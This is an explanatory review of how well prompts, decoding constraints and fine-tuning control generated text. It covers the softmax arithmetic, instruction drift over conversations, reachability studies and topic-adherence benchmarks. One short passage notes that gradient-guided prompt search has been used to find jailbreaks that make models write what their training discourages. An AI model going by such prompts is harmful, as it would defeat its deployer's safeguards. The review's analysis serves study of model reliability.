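# How far prompts can control generated text: topic adherence, decoding constraints and high-stakes use

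## How a prompt shapes generated text

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools use it repeatedly to add a little text at a time until an answer is complete. The text they start from is the prompt, which may contain a question, a document, a list of instructions or all of these. Most people try to control the output through the wording of the prompt, with instructions such as "write about diabetes", "stay under 200 words", "answer in French" or "name no drugs". Engineers can also use a decoding constraint, which restricts how the next piece of text is picked so that some outputs cannot occur. A decoding constraint guarantees that the output meets the requirements it covers, which a prompt cannot do, but it covers far fewer requirements than a prompt, which can express almost any.

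### From scores to words

The pieces of text that a model works with are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic of a single step. The network computes one score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

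p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T)

Here s(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, which is 1 unless the operator changes it.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the text so far is "Many patients live with" and the three tokens are "diabetes", "asthma" and "cats". The exponentials of the scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 28.5, gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

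Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, which here is "diabetes". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it produces "asthma" about one time in four. Temperature (T) changes these probabilities. At T = 0.5 the share of "diabetes" rises to 87.9%, and at T = 2 it falls to 54.7%. Operators usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes as the default in deployed chat systems, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. In the example, that threshold removes "cats" and keeps "asthma".

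### Why an instruction is a request

A prompt acts by changing the scores. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text X under a control condition C as a product of next-token probabilities, each of which depends on C and on the tokens already written:

P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) · p(x₂ | x₁, C) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, C) · …

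When the control is a prompt, C is extra text at the front. Suppose adding "Write only about diabetes" raises the score of "diabetes" from 3 to 5 and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

| Next token | No instruction | With the instruction | With the instruction, "asthma" excluded by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 70.5% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| asthma | 25.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| cats | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

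The instruction makes "asthma" much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because softmax never returns zero for a finite score. The word still has a chance of about one in twenty. Only the last column contains a rule, and it applies to a single word, so it doesn't keep the text from mentioning cats.

The prompt "Write only about diabetes" conditions a model on those four words having appeared earlier in the text, not on the output being about diabetes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives an example of conditioning on a property itself. A model can spell the same word with several different token strings, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses only one of them. Softmax gives every one of those strings some probability. One remedy in the paper is to condition the model on the whole string being one the tokenizer would produce, which gives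 every other string probability zero.

Even a small chance of a bad token at each step becomes large over a long answer. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text drawn by plain sampling is then almost certain to include at least one. Similarly, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the subject at each token gives a 39% chance of leaving it somewhere in 500 tokens. These figures are only a guide, because real steps are not independent. Top-k and top-p sampling help by removing improbable tokens, but they do so regardless of subject, so a likely digression remains possible. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, but the ranking depends on everything in the context, and a different user message can put "asthma" first.

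The effect of a prompt on these probabilities can be measured directly. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the open model Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 animal topics, then recomputed the probability of the same tokens under other prompts. Changing the kind of task the prompt set up had a larger effect than rewording the request. Rewording moved a token's probability by 1.0 percentage point on average, while a prompt that presented the poem as something to rate moved it by 3.4 points.

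### Instruction tuning and system prompts

After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Given "Please write a poem about a rabbit", it may well add a second request, because requests often come in lists. Marklová and colleagues found that their base model tended not to write a poem until they added markers that set the text out as an exchange between a user and an assistant. Developers address this problem with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with responses that follow them. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards responses that people prefer. Both kinds of training make compliance far more probable, but the model still uses softmax to compute the probability of each token.

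The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a deployer, such as a company running a customer-service bot, puts before the user's messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, describe the usual hope that the model will follow these instructions throughout the conversation. The model receives them at the start of the same token sequence that contains everything the user types. Researchers have proposed training models to prioritize system text over user text, and user text over tool output. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, cites later work that found such rankings unreliable.

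Recent measurements suggest that putting instructions in the system prompt does not reliably improve compliance. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simultaneous rules that a program could check, such as word counts and forbidden words. With 160 rules, two models complied better when the rules were in the system prompt, two complied worse, and one showed no difference. With 80 rules, no model produced any response that satisfied all of them, whatever their position or format. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions in different parts of the input. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in a tool description to 65% when the input repeated it, and the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its position did.

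### Four places to apply control

A developer can influence generated text by changing the prompt, the model's weights or the decoder, or by processing the finished text. *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026) compares the first three. A prompt needs no training, takes effect at once and can address tone, structure and content together. Fine-tuning the weights requires data and computing power but gives more consistent results. Changing the decoder can enforce some requirements on words and length but has little effect on framing or tone.

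The fourth option is to check the finished text and reject, repair or flag it. McMillan gives a practical reason to do this in software, where a coding agent reads a file of project conventions but the file can't confirm that the agent followed them. Automated tests and style checkers can catch violations. Checks work best where a program can decide whether the text meets the requirement. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) points out that faulty code fails a test, while a research plan can exceed its budget and still read as complete.

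Soft control is any method that makes a wanted property more likely without ensuring it. A hard constraint is a rule that every completed output must satisfy, because the system cannot produce an output that violates it. Prompts and fine-tuning are soft. The decoder can work either way: raising the score of a word is soft, while removing every continuation that would break a rule, for instance by masking tokens, is hard. A check after generation can give a comparable assurance about what reaches the reader, provided that it tests the rule exactly and that the operator accepts getting no answer some of the time. (Usage varies. Liang and colleagues call control of structure and vocabulary "hard" and control of sentiment, style or topic "soft", which sorts tasks by kind and says nothing about guarantees.)

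Ji and colleagues give a formula in which the two kinds of control occupy separate terms. At each step the decoder chooses a probability distribution q over tokens so as to

maximise Σ q(v)·s(v) − λΩ(q), with q restricted to an allowed set C.

The first term favours high-scoring tokens. The second, weighted by λ, penalises some property of the distribution, such as being too concentrated. With a suitable choice of Ω, the solution is ordinary temperature sampling. The set C can exclude tokens regardless of their scores. Prompts and fine-tuning change the scores s, while hard constraints change C. When the decoder samples from the full softmax, no finite change to s can exclude a token as a restriction on C can. Reachability is the separate question of whether any prompt would produce a given output.

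### From control codes to instructions

Controlling generated text through plain wording is fairly new. Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022) survey earlier methods in *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*. CTRL, a 2019 model, learned in training to associate short control codes with genres of text, so a user could select a genre by supplying its code. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 left the model's weights unchanged and used a separate classifier to shift next-token probabilities towards a wanted attribute. Keyword2Text raised the probability of required words and their near-synonyms at each step. The GPT models meanwhile popularised writing the requirement into the context in ordinary language.

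Carlsson and colleagues saw a trade-off between these lines of work. Methods that adjusted probabilities could act at an exact point in the text, but they could not express much and the model could not plan around them. Prompts could express nearly anything but gave little control over any particular point. Instruction tuning has since made prompting the usual way to control a model. The models behind the 2022 judgement, including GPT-2, had no such training, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

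### Does the influence of a prompt fade with distance?

Carlsson and colleagues argued that the prompt's hold is weak because it influences the next token less the further that token lies from it. They credited the point to Zou, Yin and colleagues (2021), who reported in *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting* that answers from a 2.86-billion-parameter Chinese model drifted off the question as they grew longer. In one example the model, asked which moment the writer would like to live in forever, told a rambling story about a boyfriend left at home. Zou and colleagues blamed distance, and to counter it they favoured candidate texts from which the model could predict the prompt. Their diagnosis was plausible, but they had only observed texts drifting and had not isolated distance as the cause.

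The results of Carlsson and colleagues are consistent with the claim but do not settle it. When they asked GPT-2 Large to include a few given words in a 32-token passage, it included 72% of them. This fell to 57% when they also supplied three sentences of context for the passage to continue. Their own design, which feeds in the instruction again at every step, included 98% without the context and 97% with it. The added context gave the model both more text to process and something else to follow, and either could explain GPT-2 Large's drop.

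*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures the fading more directly. Xiang gave small open models pairs of prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and tracked the difference that the prompts left in each model's internal states. After t tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly as t raised to the power −α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, so it fell to about two thirds of its size each time the text doubled in length. Xiang also proves that for a broad class of transformers (the architecture behind current language models) the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths tested.

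In ordinary use, a prompt keeps its effect mainly through the text the model has already generated, and holding the continuation fixed removes this route. If the first paragraph of an answer is about diabetes, that paragraph makes a second one about diabetes likely, even when the instruction itself has little direct influence left. How far the prompt's effect fades also varies between models. When Marklová and colleagues compared the "write" and "rate" prompts token by token, the gap narrowed over 100 tokens in all five of their models, but in two of them, from the Gemma and Qwen families, it levelled off well before closing.

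Distance is also a poor guide to which part of a long input a model uses. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes the 2023 finding that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. An opening prompt is therefore in one of the better positions, even though it is farthest from the text being generated. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that the shape of this bias changes with the model, the context length and the task. Models have also improved. In Eliav's tests, recall of facts from a supplied document stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Adherence to a standing instruction probably declines at shorter lengths, because applying an instruction unprompted is harder than finding a fact on request.

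A prompt's influence can weaken over a conversation. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 chatbots drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds of dialogue. In the smaller Llama 2 model they examined, attention to the system prompt (the weight the network gave its tokens) stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped when a new turn began, whereas distance alone would have produced a smooth decline. Newer models also drift, though the best drift less. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave models one constraint at the start of a 50-turn conversation, and accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. Replacing the constraint with a new one partway through brought accuracy back to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

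In coding agents, too, compliance with an instruction is more clearly linked to how much the model has written since than to where the instruction appears. Across 1,650 sessions with Claude models, McMillan detected no effect from moving an instruction between the top and bottom of a 250-line file, although the data could not rule out a small one. Each additional function the agent wrote was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, with much of the decline occurring within the first three or four functions.

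Models sometimes depart from requirements they can still restate, so fading does not explain every failure. Kruthof gave seven models research briefs with fixed requirements, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. The models restated the requirements almost perfectly when asked, but their proposals often departed from them. The share of runs with a correct restatement and at least one stretched or broken requirement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these departures were stretches, and a second, stricter AI judge put every model's rate higher. Runs in which the user typed only "Continue" for the same number of turns stayed closer to the brief, which suggests that the competing requests contributed more to the departures than the length of the exchange did. Having the models review the brief partway through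 lowered the rate for some of them but not for others.

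## What it means for a model to be controllable

When a model breaks an instruction, a different wording might have worked, or perhaps no prompt would have. A failure rate does not distinguish the two cases. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, adapts terms that do from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, and applies them to language models and image generators. People who write prompts tend to assume that the model can produce the output they want (reachability), that it can do so whatever came earlier in the conversation (controllability), and that the output will track the request (calibration).

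### Reachability, controllability and calibration

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a process with a starting point x₀, the text already in the context, and inputs u, the messages that follow. A readout function turns each reply into a value y, such as its length in words. The reachable set contains every value that some allowed sequence of inputs produces after t turns:

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U produce y at turn t }

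A model is controllable on a set of wanted values if, after some number of turns, inputs from the allowed set U can bring it from any starting point to any of those values. A single starting point from which this fails makes the model uncontrollable on that set, so there is also a looser definition. The α-controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting points.

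The paper's illustration has four openings: an empty context, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The allowed inputs are requests for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Suppose the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, and the other lengths from fewer. The reachable set is defined for a single opening, so for "Hi" it might contain 2, 3 and 8 but not 5. The controllable set is defined across all four openings, and α is the largest share of them from which a length in the set may be unreachable. The set is {2, 3, 5, 8} when α = 0.25 and empty when α = 0.

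Calibration is how closely the value a model produces matches the value requested. It differs from reachability, which doesn't depend on which request produced which value. If a model writes eight words when the user asks for two, and two when the user asks for eight, both lengths are reachable, but the user gets the wrong one each time. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by the correlation between requests and outputs and by the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between them.

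Some models in the experiments had only one of the two properties. The image generators FLUX-s and SDXL could produce the full range of colour saturation, but an image's saturation was almost unrelated to the percentage requested (the correlation was below 0.1). The language model SmolLM3-3B nearly always gave the right kind of number when asked for an even or an odd one, but it was not controllable, because from some openings it never produced one of the two kinds.

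### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

Nobody can calculate the reachable set of a large model from its weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it. They fix a starting point, draw m input sequences at random, run the model on each and record the resulting values. If the values are continuous, they divide the range into N bins and accept a small margin of error γ.

The number of samples follows from a short argument. Let p be the smallest probability worth detecting. A bin that the inputs hit with probability at least p escapes a single draw with probability at most 1 − p, and escapes all m draws with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound, with the added condition that there are at least as many samples as bins:

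m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

For two output classes, such as safe and unsafe, with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the test needs 368 samples, because log(0.025)/log(0.99) is 367.04. With at least 95% confidence, those 368 replies include every class that the inputs produce at least 1% of the time. The number of classes matters much less than p does. With 100 classes and p = 0.05, the test needs only 149 samples.

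The test can miss any class rarer than p. A class that appears once in a thousand replies has a 69% chance of being absent from all 368, which affects how many clean tests a deployer needs. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee also holds only for the inputs, openings and readout that the tester chose. It does not cover users who phrase requests differently or try to break the system, because their inputs come from a different distribution.

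Estimating controllability takes far more samples. The tester samples k openings, estimates a reachable set for each and keeps the values common to all of them. This requires k ≥ log(ε·δ_C)/log(1 − α), where ε is the tolerated error in the final set and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the tester needs 57 openings. The risk of error in each reachable set, δ_R, accumulates across openings, since the overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ. A δ_R of 0.05 would leave an overall confidence of about 5%. Lowering it to 0.001 raises the confidence to about 90%, but each opening then needs 757 samples, or about 43,000 conversations in all, for a question with two possible answers.

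### Asking for a level of formality

The main language experiment used three small open models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B), each with three to four billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues asked each model for a story with a given formality, drawn at random between 0% and 100%, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score was off, they told the model in the next message whether the text was too formal or too informal and gave both the requested and the scored figure. This continued for up to five turns. The openings were unrelated conversation starters written by another model. One version of the request included no examples, and the other included five, ranging from "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" (100%) to "hey man how's it goin" (0%).

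Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B was not. Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, examples alone helped more than five turns of feedback without examples, while for SmolLM3-3B feedback helped more. Models often overshot after feedback, even though it included the exact size of the error. In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B seems to have started from the example nearest the request and changed a few words. When asked for 25.65%, it first wrote a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%, and then one about being fed up with the rain, which scored 25.24%. Part of its success therefore came from the examples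 in the prompt, which already covered the whole scale.

Results on one task did not predict results on another. The table shows what share of the requested range each model could reach from every sampled opening, with five examples and five turns.

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| String length, 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
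| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

When asked for long words, Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. These figures come from greedy decoding. Sampling left the broad pattern unchanged but made calibration worse.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models of different sizes on formality, without examples. The controllable range kept growing up to the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Random output would miss by 0.33, the average distance between two numbers drawn independently from 0 to 1. The Qwen model's output did vary with the request, but a model that always wrote text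 of formality 0.5 would have about the same average error.

Some of this error may come from the measurement. People have no settled idea of what 34% formal means, and the model had to guess the scale of one particular scoring network. Measurement does not explain the errors in string length, which a program can count exactly. The more serious limit on these results is that the models tested are far smaller than the systems most people use. Eliav tested stronger systems, but measured compliance with only one set of instructions, so those tests do not show what other instructions could have achieved.

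### Some prompt, or an ordinary instruction

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) give a much more optimistic picture of control. They allowed any string of tokens as a prompt, readable or not. For each passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they picked a target for the next token. A program then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. The program repeatedly swapped tokens in the prompt, using the model's weights to work out which swaps would help.

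On Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, the search found a prompt that produced the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model had ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. These results are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. They also cover only a single next token, which is far less than a page of text with a given property.

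Bhargava and colleagues define reachability in nearly the same way as Cheng and colleagues, but the two groups reach very different results, largely because they allow different inputs. Bhargava and colleagues let U contain every short token string and count a target as reachable if any one of them works. Cheng and colleagues fill U with ordinary requests built from a template. Their models failed on these requests, even though they had verified that some input could produce the formality levels they asked for.

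Knowing that a suitable string exists is of limited use to someone writing a prompt, because the search for it requires access to the weights and a target known in advance. Someone who already has the exact text doesn't need the model to write it. (A search can aim at a topic instead of an exact text, as the section on writing on a required topic describes.) Finding the string can also be hard in principle. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a prompt of limited length will bring a model's answers within a given error is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and the searches on Wikitext show that many cases are easy.

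A prompt found by search may also fail on new questions. Yu and colleagues bound the gap between a prompt's success rate on a set of test questions and its rate on all questions from the same source. For ten-token prompts and a vocabulary of 32,000, their bound requires about 90,000 test questions to keep the gap below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A prompt fixed before the test needs far fewer, but this bound has to cover every possible ten-token prompt at once, including whichever one happens to suit the sample.

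Wide reachability is a drawback for anyone who wants to prevent a particular output. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that an output may be reachable even when its initial probability is low. Other researchers had already used the same search method to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model write what its training discourages. A deployer controls the system prompt but not the rest of the input, which may contain a jailbreak.

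### What a prompt cannot add to a model

Short prompts cannot produce every possible output, because there are far fewer prompts than outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, and greedy decoding turns each into one output. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible hundred-token outputs, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of them. This hardly matters in practice, because nearly all possible outputs of that length are gibberish.

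Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identify a limit that does affect useful text. It comes from attention, the step in which a transformer updates its representation of each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A prompt placed in front of some content adds more positions to attend to. If A is the share of attention that one content token gave another before, and a is the share that the prompt now takes, the new share is

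A′ = A(1 − a).

Suppose "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to "soup". If a prompt takes half of the attention, "salad" gets 30% and "soup" gets 20%. The ratio is still 3 to 2, and no prompt placed before these words can change it within the layer. The prompt changes the layer's output from t to a·v + (1 − a)·t, where a is the share of attention the prompt takes and v is a vector that depends on the prompt and not on the content. This shifts every output toward v. With a longer prompt, v becomes a mixture of several such vectors. Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, can change the ratio of attention between "salad" and "soup".

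Petrov and colleagues tested how far a model can be controlled with prefix-tuning, which replaces the words of a prompt with trained numerical vectors at every layer. Any ordinary prompt can be written as such a prefix, so if no prefix can teach a model a task, no ordinary prompt can either. They trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%, because descending order requires attending to the largest digits first and the model had learned to attend to the smallest.

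Prefixes did far better when the model already had the skill. Another small model was trained on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each. When nothing indicated which task to do, it performed one at random. With a trained prefix, it performed the right one with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix also combined two of the skills, sorting the digits and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, prefix training reached only 1% accuracy. A small update to the weights of a similar model reached 92% accuracy on counting, with the same number of trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%.

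On this account, a prompt can select and combine skills a model learned in training but cannot add new ones. The attention argument is exact only for the first layer. Later layers receive representations that the prompt has already changed, so their attention can shift, though less freely than under fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues used toy models and left open how far these limits apply to large ones. Large models have learned so many skills that everyday requests may rarely require a new one.

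Other work supports the idea that training restricts what a prompt can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) studies prompts made of trained vectors. For one-layer transformers with fixed weights, it constructs two examples that share a token and proves that no such prompt can make the model reproduce both. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates a similar limit with coin flips. A model trained on coins of every possible bias learns to estimate a coin's bias from the flips it has seen. No prompt can turn it into an ideal predictor for a coin that has one of just two known biases. Flips in the prompt can draw its estimate towards a single value, but they cannot make it rule out every value except the two possible ones. Trained vectors improved its predictions without removing the limit.

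### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Four months after their sorting experiments, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) published a result that appears to contradict those findings. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* extends universality to trained prompts on transformers with one layer and one head, for a broad class of smooth functions.

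These prompts consist of numerical vectors, not words, and a vector can carry an enormous amount of information. The 2023 paper had already described a transformer in which one vector serves as a lookup table that sets the response to every possible input token. However, *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* also proves that the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset can grow exponentially. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights becomes universal given the right vectors. Such a layer has not been trained on language, so universality in this sense is no evidence that a model will follow a written instruction.

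Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, come closer to ordinary prompting because their prompts are made of tokens. They prove that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable prompt. The prompt is a program written in a small instruction set, and the transformer runs it step by step, writing out its intermediate work. They built this transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the proof shows that the architecture allows fully programmable prompting, but not whether training ever produces a model with that ability.

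Yu and colleagues prove that, when prompts are made of tokens, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can give every possible set of answers within a fixed error if the length of the prompt may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. They see no conflict with the universality proofs, which rely on trained vectors or on specially constructed transformers. The limit arises because the model's outputs for two different questions become more alike as the prompt grows. Once the prompt is far longer than the answer, questions of the same length that end in the same token tend to get the same answer.

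Short prompts have the opposite weakness. Yu and colleagues prove that if the answer grows much faster than the prompt, the prompt's effect on the average probability per token shrinks towards zero. A four-word instruction can still influence a long article, because the average effect can be small even when the effect on the opening is large, and the opening then helps to keep the rest on its subject.

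## Writing on a required topic

Topic adherence is the degree to which a text keeps to its assigned subject. Readers can't judge it without knowing where the subject ends, and prompts seldom specify that. Suppose a clinic asks a model for a 400-word leaflet about the flu vaccine. The first 240 words explain who should have it and what side effects to expect, the next 60 explain which insurance plans cover it, and the last 100 explain how deductibles work and when to change plans. The leaflet's adherence depends on whether "subject" means a label, a subtopic, a stance or a share of the text.

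### Four meanings of "on topic"

A label is the category from a fixed list that best fits the whole text. If the list is Health, Finance and Sport, the leaflet passes because most of it is about health. A leaflet about vitamins would also pass.

A subtopic is the particular subject the request names, here the flu vaccine. The vitamin leaflet now fails, but the insurance leaflet is harder to judge. Its 60 words on coverage arguably belong, because someone deciding whether to book an appointment needs to know who pays. Its advice on deductibles is off topic, but it follows so naturally from the text on coverage that no single sentence looks like a change of subject.

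The clinic probably also has a stance in mind. It would reject a leaflet that argued against the vaccine throughout, even if the label and subtopic were right. Stance is strictly separate from topic, but people who write "about the flu vaccine" in a prompt often assume the intended stance is obvious.

Share is the proportion of the text that stays on the subject, and it depends on how broadly the subtopic is defined. The leaflet scores 60% if coverage counts as off topic and 75% if it counts as on topic. Unlike a single label for the whole text, a share shows when only part of the text drifts off topic.

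A scoring rule can mix these meanings. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) has a language model judge how closely a fragment of text relates to an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 4. A sentence about car maintenance scores 0 if the instruction was about cooking pasta, while a fragment containing most or all of the instruction's key concepts scores 4. One example pairs an instruction about Python programming with a sentence about snake species, which shares a word with the instruction but not a subject. The scale covers label and subtopic but not stance. The judge must also ignore grammar and coherence, so a jumble of vaccine terms could score as well as a usable sentence.

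### How classifiers score topic

Many experiments use topic labels because a program can assign them easily. A topic classifier, which is a model trained on labeled texts, gives each label a probability, and the experimenter takes the most probable one. Control effectiveness is the percentage of generated texts whose predicted label matches the requested one.

The usual training data is AG News, a collection of news articles with four labels: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. There is no Health label, so a classifier has to give the vaccine leaflet one of these four. If it chose Science/Technology, the insurance passage would not affect the score, but if that passage made it choose Business, the whole leaflet would count as a failure. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025), a study of models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, still uses the four labels.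 Some of its samples fit their labels loosely. One World sample describes an essay on teaching in the Arab World, and a Sci-tech sample discusses mental and physical illness.

A classifier can also be accurate on its training material but unreliable elsewhere. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, point out that researchers usually train classifiers on an existing collection and then apply them to generated text that looks different. Results from topic classifiers support this concern. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested three on AG News itself, and each labelled about 94% or 95% of the articles correctly. On text generated by one system, however, the share they labelled as on topic ranged from 65.9% to 81.9%.

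### Older control methods against prompts

Lorandi and Belz compared control methods whose inventors had each used different data and a different classifier. They searched an archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023, kept systems with working public code, and added two prompted models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. In the topic test, each of seven systems continued the same 7,231 openings for every topic it supported, with three random seeds. The openings were web text, first lines of stories, captions and 35 general phrases. Lorandi and Belz scored the results with three classifiers and averaged the scores.

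| System | DistilBERT | BERT | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 87.0% | 85.6% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 85.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| PPLM | 68.6% | 65.9% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| CAT-PAW | 58.3% | 55.2% | 72.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 59.2% | 59.9% | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 53.7% | 53.5% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 50.3% | 48.5% | 38.8% | 45.9% |
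| CTRL | 42.2% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Falcon 40B, two examples | 41.0% | 40.8% | 35.1% | 39.0% |

Prior CTG steers a GPT-2 model with trained numerical prefixes, while GeDi and PPLM (the Plug and Play Language Model) use additional models to adjust next-token probabilities. All three methods steer models far smaller than Llama 2 70B, yet they scored well above it. Guessing among four labels would score 25%, so the prompted models had some control over topic, but not much. Both prompted models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

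Some of the gap comes from the way the test defined topic. Prior CTG and GeDi have built-in control settings for World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, the same categories that the classifiers recognise. The prompted models were only instructed to write a fluent text with, for example, "a World topic". "World" means international affairs when it names a newspaper section, but it could mean almost anything in ordinary English. Most systems scored lowest on World and Business, while Prior CTG and GeDi did well on all four labels.

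PPLM and CAT-PAW had a different kind of advantage, because they supported only one of the four topics, Science/Technology, which was the easiest for every system. Their scores are therefore the percentage of their texts that a classifier labelled Science/Technology. DeBERTa gave them much higher scores than the other classifiers did and gave the prompted models lower ones, so PPLM would have ranked first if DeBERTa had been the only classifier used. Both differences would happen if DeBERTa assigned the Science/Technology label too often. It consists of four separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label, and their probabilities may not be on a common scale.

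The openings mattered as well. Web text supplied 5,000 of the 7,231, and an opening taken from a web page often has a subject of its own. A model asked for a sports text that begins with a sentence about tax has to follow two conflicting signals. The 35 general phrases, such as "In summary", leave the subject open. On these, Prior CTG scored 89.7% and CAT-PAW 76.5%, both higher than their overall averages. (Their inventors had reported 97.8% and 49.1% on such phrases, each with a single classifier.)

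Adding two examples to the prompt lowered the scores of both prompted models, but this is weak evidence that examples harm topic control in general, because the examples were poor. The one for Business is a sentence about a sail that a company plans to fly, which many readers would classify as technology. The template for Llama 2 also wrongly places the marker that ends a user's turn after the model's sample answers.

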